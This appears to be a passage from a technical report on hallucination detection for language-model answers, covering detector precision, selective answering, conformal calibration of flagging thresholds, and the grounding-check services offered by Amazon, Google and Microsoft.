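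A detector's results also depend on how often the model is wrong. At the error rates in *HalluScan*, a detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of correct ones would be right in 96% of its flags on Natural Questions but only 17% on ARC. Cherif also found that thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA or Natural Questions gave an average F1 of only 0.06 on ARC. Their F1 of 0.82–0.85 on the first two datasets is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every answer would have scored about 0.85 on Natural Questions and 0.96 on TruthfulQA.

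### Answering selectively

A developer can also choose a threshold by the accuracy of the answers that remain after flagging. The developer then also has to report how many answers the system keeps, because it can reach high accuracy by keeping very few of them. In the invented example, flagging on either score raises accuracy from 85% to 94%, but the system keeps only 732 of its 1,000 answers.

Strict selection helps only if the score ranks answers well. When Cherif sorted the 600 answers by self-consistency, 73% of those in the eighth with the lowest agreement were wrong, but so were 36% of those in the eighth with the highest agreement.

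A system can respond to a low score by searching for documents instead of withholding the answer. Xie and colleagues use their confidence score to decide when to search. On TriviaQA, searching for 58% of the questions gave 95% of the accuracy gain from searching for all of them. An agreement score could also be used this way, but it would require several samples before the search, and it might not trigger a search when the model repeats the same error across samples.

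### Conformal calibration and its assumption

Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known catch rate. Suppose a developer has 99 wrong answers and sorts their doubt scores from lowest to highest. These scores divide the scale into 100 gaps, including the two ends. If new wrong answers resemble the old ones, the next one is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps. Five gaps lie below the fifth-lowest score, so a threshold there has a 5% chance of missing the next wrong answer.

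The developer first combines the two signals into one score, for example by putting both doubt scores on a common scale and taking the higher. The developer then calibrates the flagging threshold on the combined score, which accounts for any dependence between the checks in the labelled answers. Guaranteeing a 95% catch rate requires at least 19 known errors. With exactly 19, the threshold is the lowest combined score among them.

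The method does not limit false alarms, which is why Sinha's detector could flag most of the good answers too. The catch rate is also an average over all errors, so a detector could catch 95% overall while missing every repeated error backed by a bad page, if such errors made up 5% of the total.

The assumption that new errors resemble old ones can fail when the developer changes the model, the documents go out of date or users start asking different questions. Suppose 40 of the next 100 errors come from a newly outdated page, and all 40 pass both checks. The system can then catch at most 60% of the errors, even though the original calculation was correct. A change in the error rate alone doesn't affect the 95% figure, which concerns only wrong answers, but it does change the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Developers therefore need to label new answers and recalibrate from time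 to time.

### What commercial grounding checks offer

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell grounding checks that compare an answer with text the developer supplies. These checks don't measure agreement across samples, so a developer who wants both signals has to measure agreement separately.

| Service | Result | Threshold | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Grounding and relevance scores | The developer sets one for each score, from 0 to 0.99 | 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 for the question and 5,000 for the answer |
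| Google's check grounding API | Support score from 0 to 1, with citations | 0.6 by default, for citations only | 200 source texts of up to 10,000 characters each, and 4,096 words and full stops in the answer |
| Microsoft's groundedness detection | True-or-false verdict and the percentage of ungrounded text | The service supplies the verdict | Supports English only, with length limits that depend on the mode |

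Amazon's cloud division, AWS, blocks or reports an answer if either score falls below its threshold. The grounding threshold has no default, since AWS's *API GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig* lists it as a required setting. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational and reasoning uses, but only on Standard, the newer of two versions. The older version, Classic, lowers the score for any information that the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, so the same answer can score differently in the two versions. AWS advises developers to retest their thresholds after switching.

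The relevance score is meant to identify answers that the source supports but that don't address the question. In Amazon's example, the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. The answer "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score.

According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the default threshold of 0.6 sets how strong the evidence must be before the service cites a source for a claim. Developers must decide separately what overall support score is acceptable. The service treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly supported sentence as ungrounded. In one of Google's examples, the answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic*, then says that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second sentence gets no citation, and the answer scores 0.54. In a long answer,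 the overall score can hide one false sentence, but developers can request a score for each claim and flag the answer based on the lowest score.

Microsoft's service can also correct an answer. In Microsoft's example, the answer gives a product's version as 2.1, the source gives 2.2, and the service changes the answer to 2.2. If the source were out of date, the same feature could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* tells users to keep their sources accurate and up to date, particularly in fields such as healthcare.
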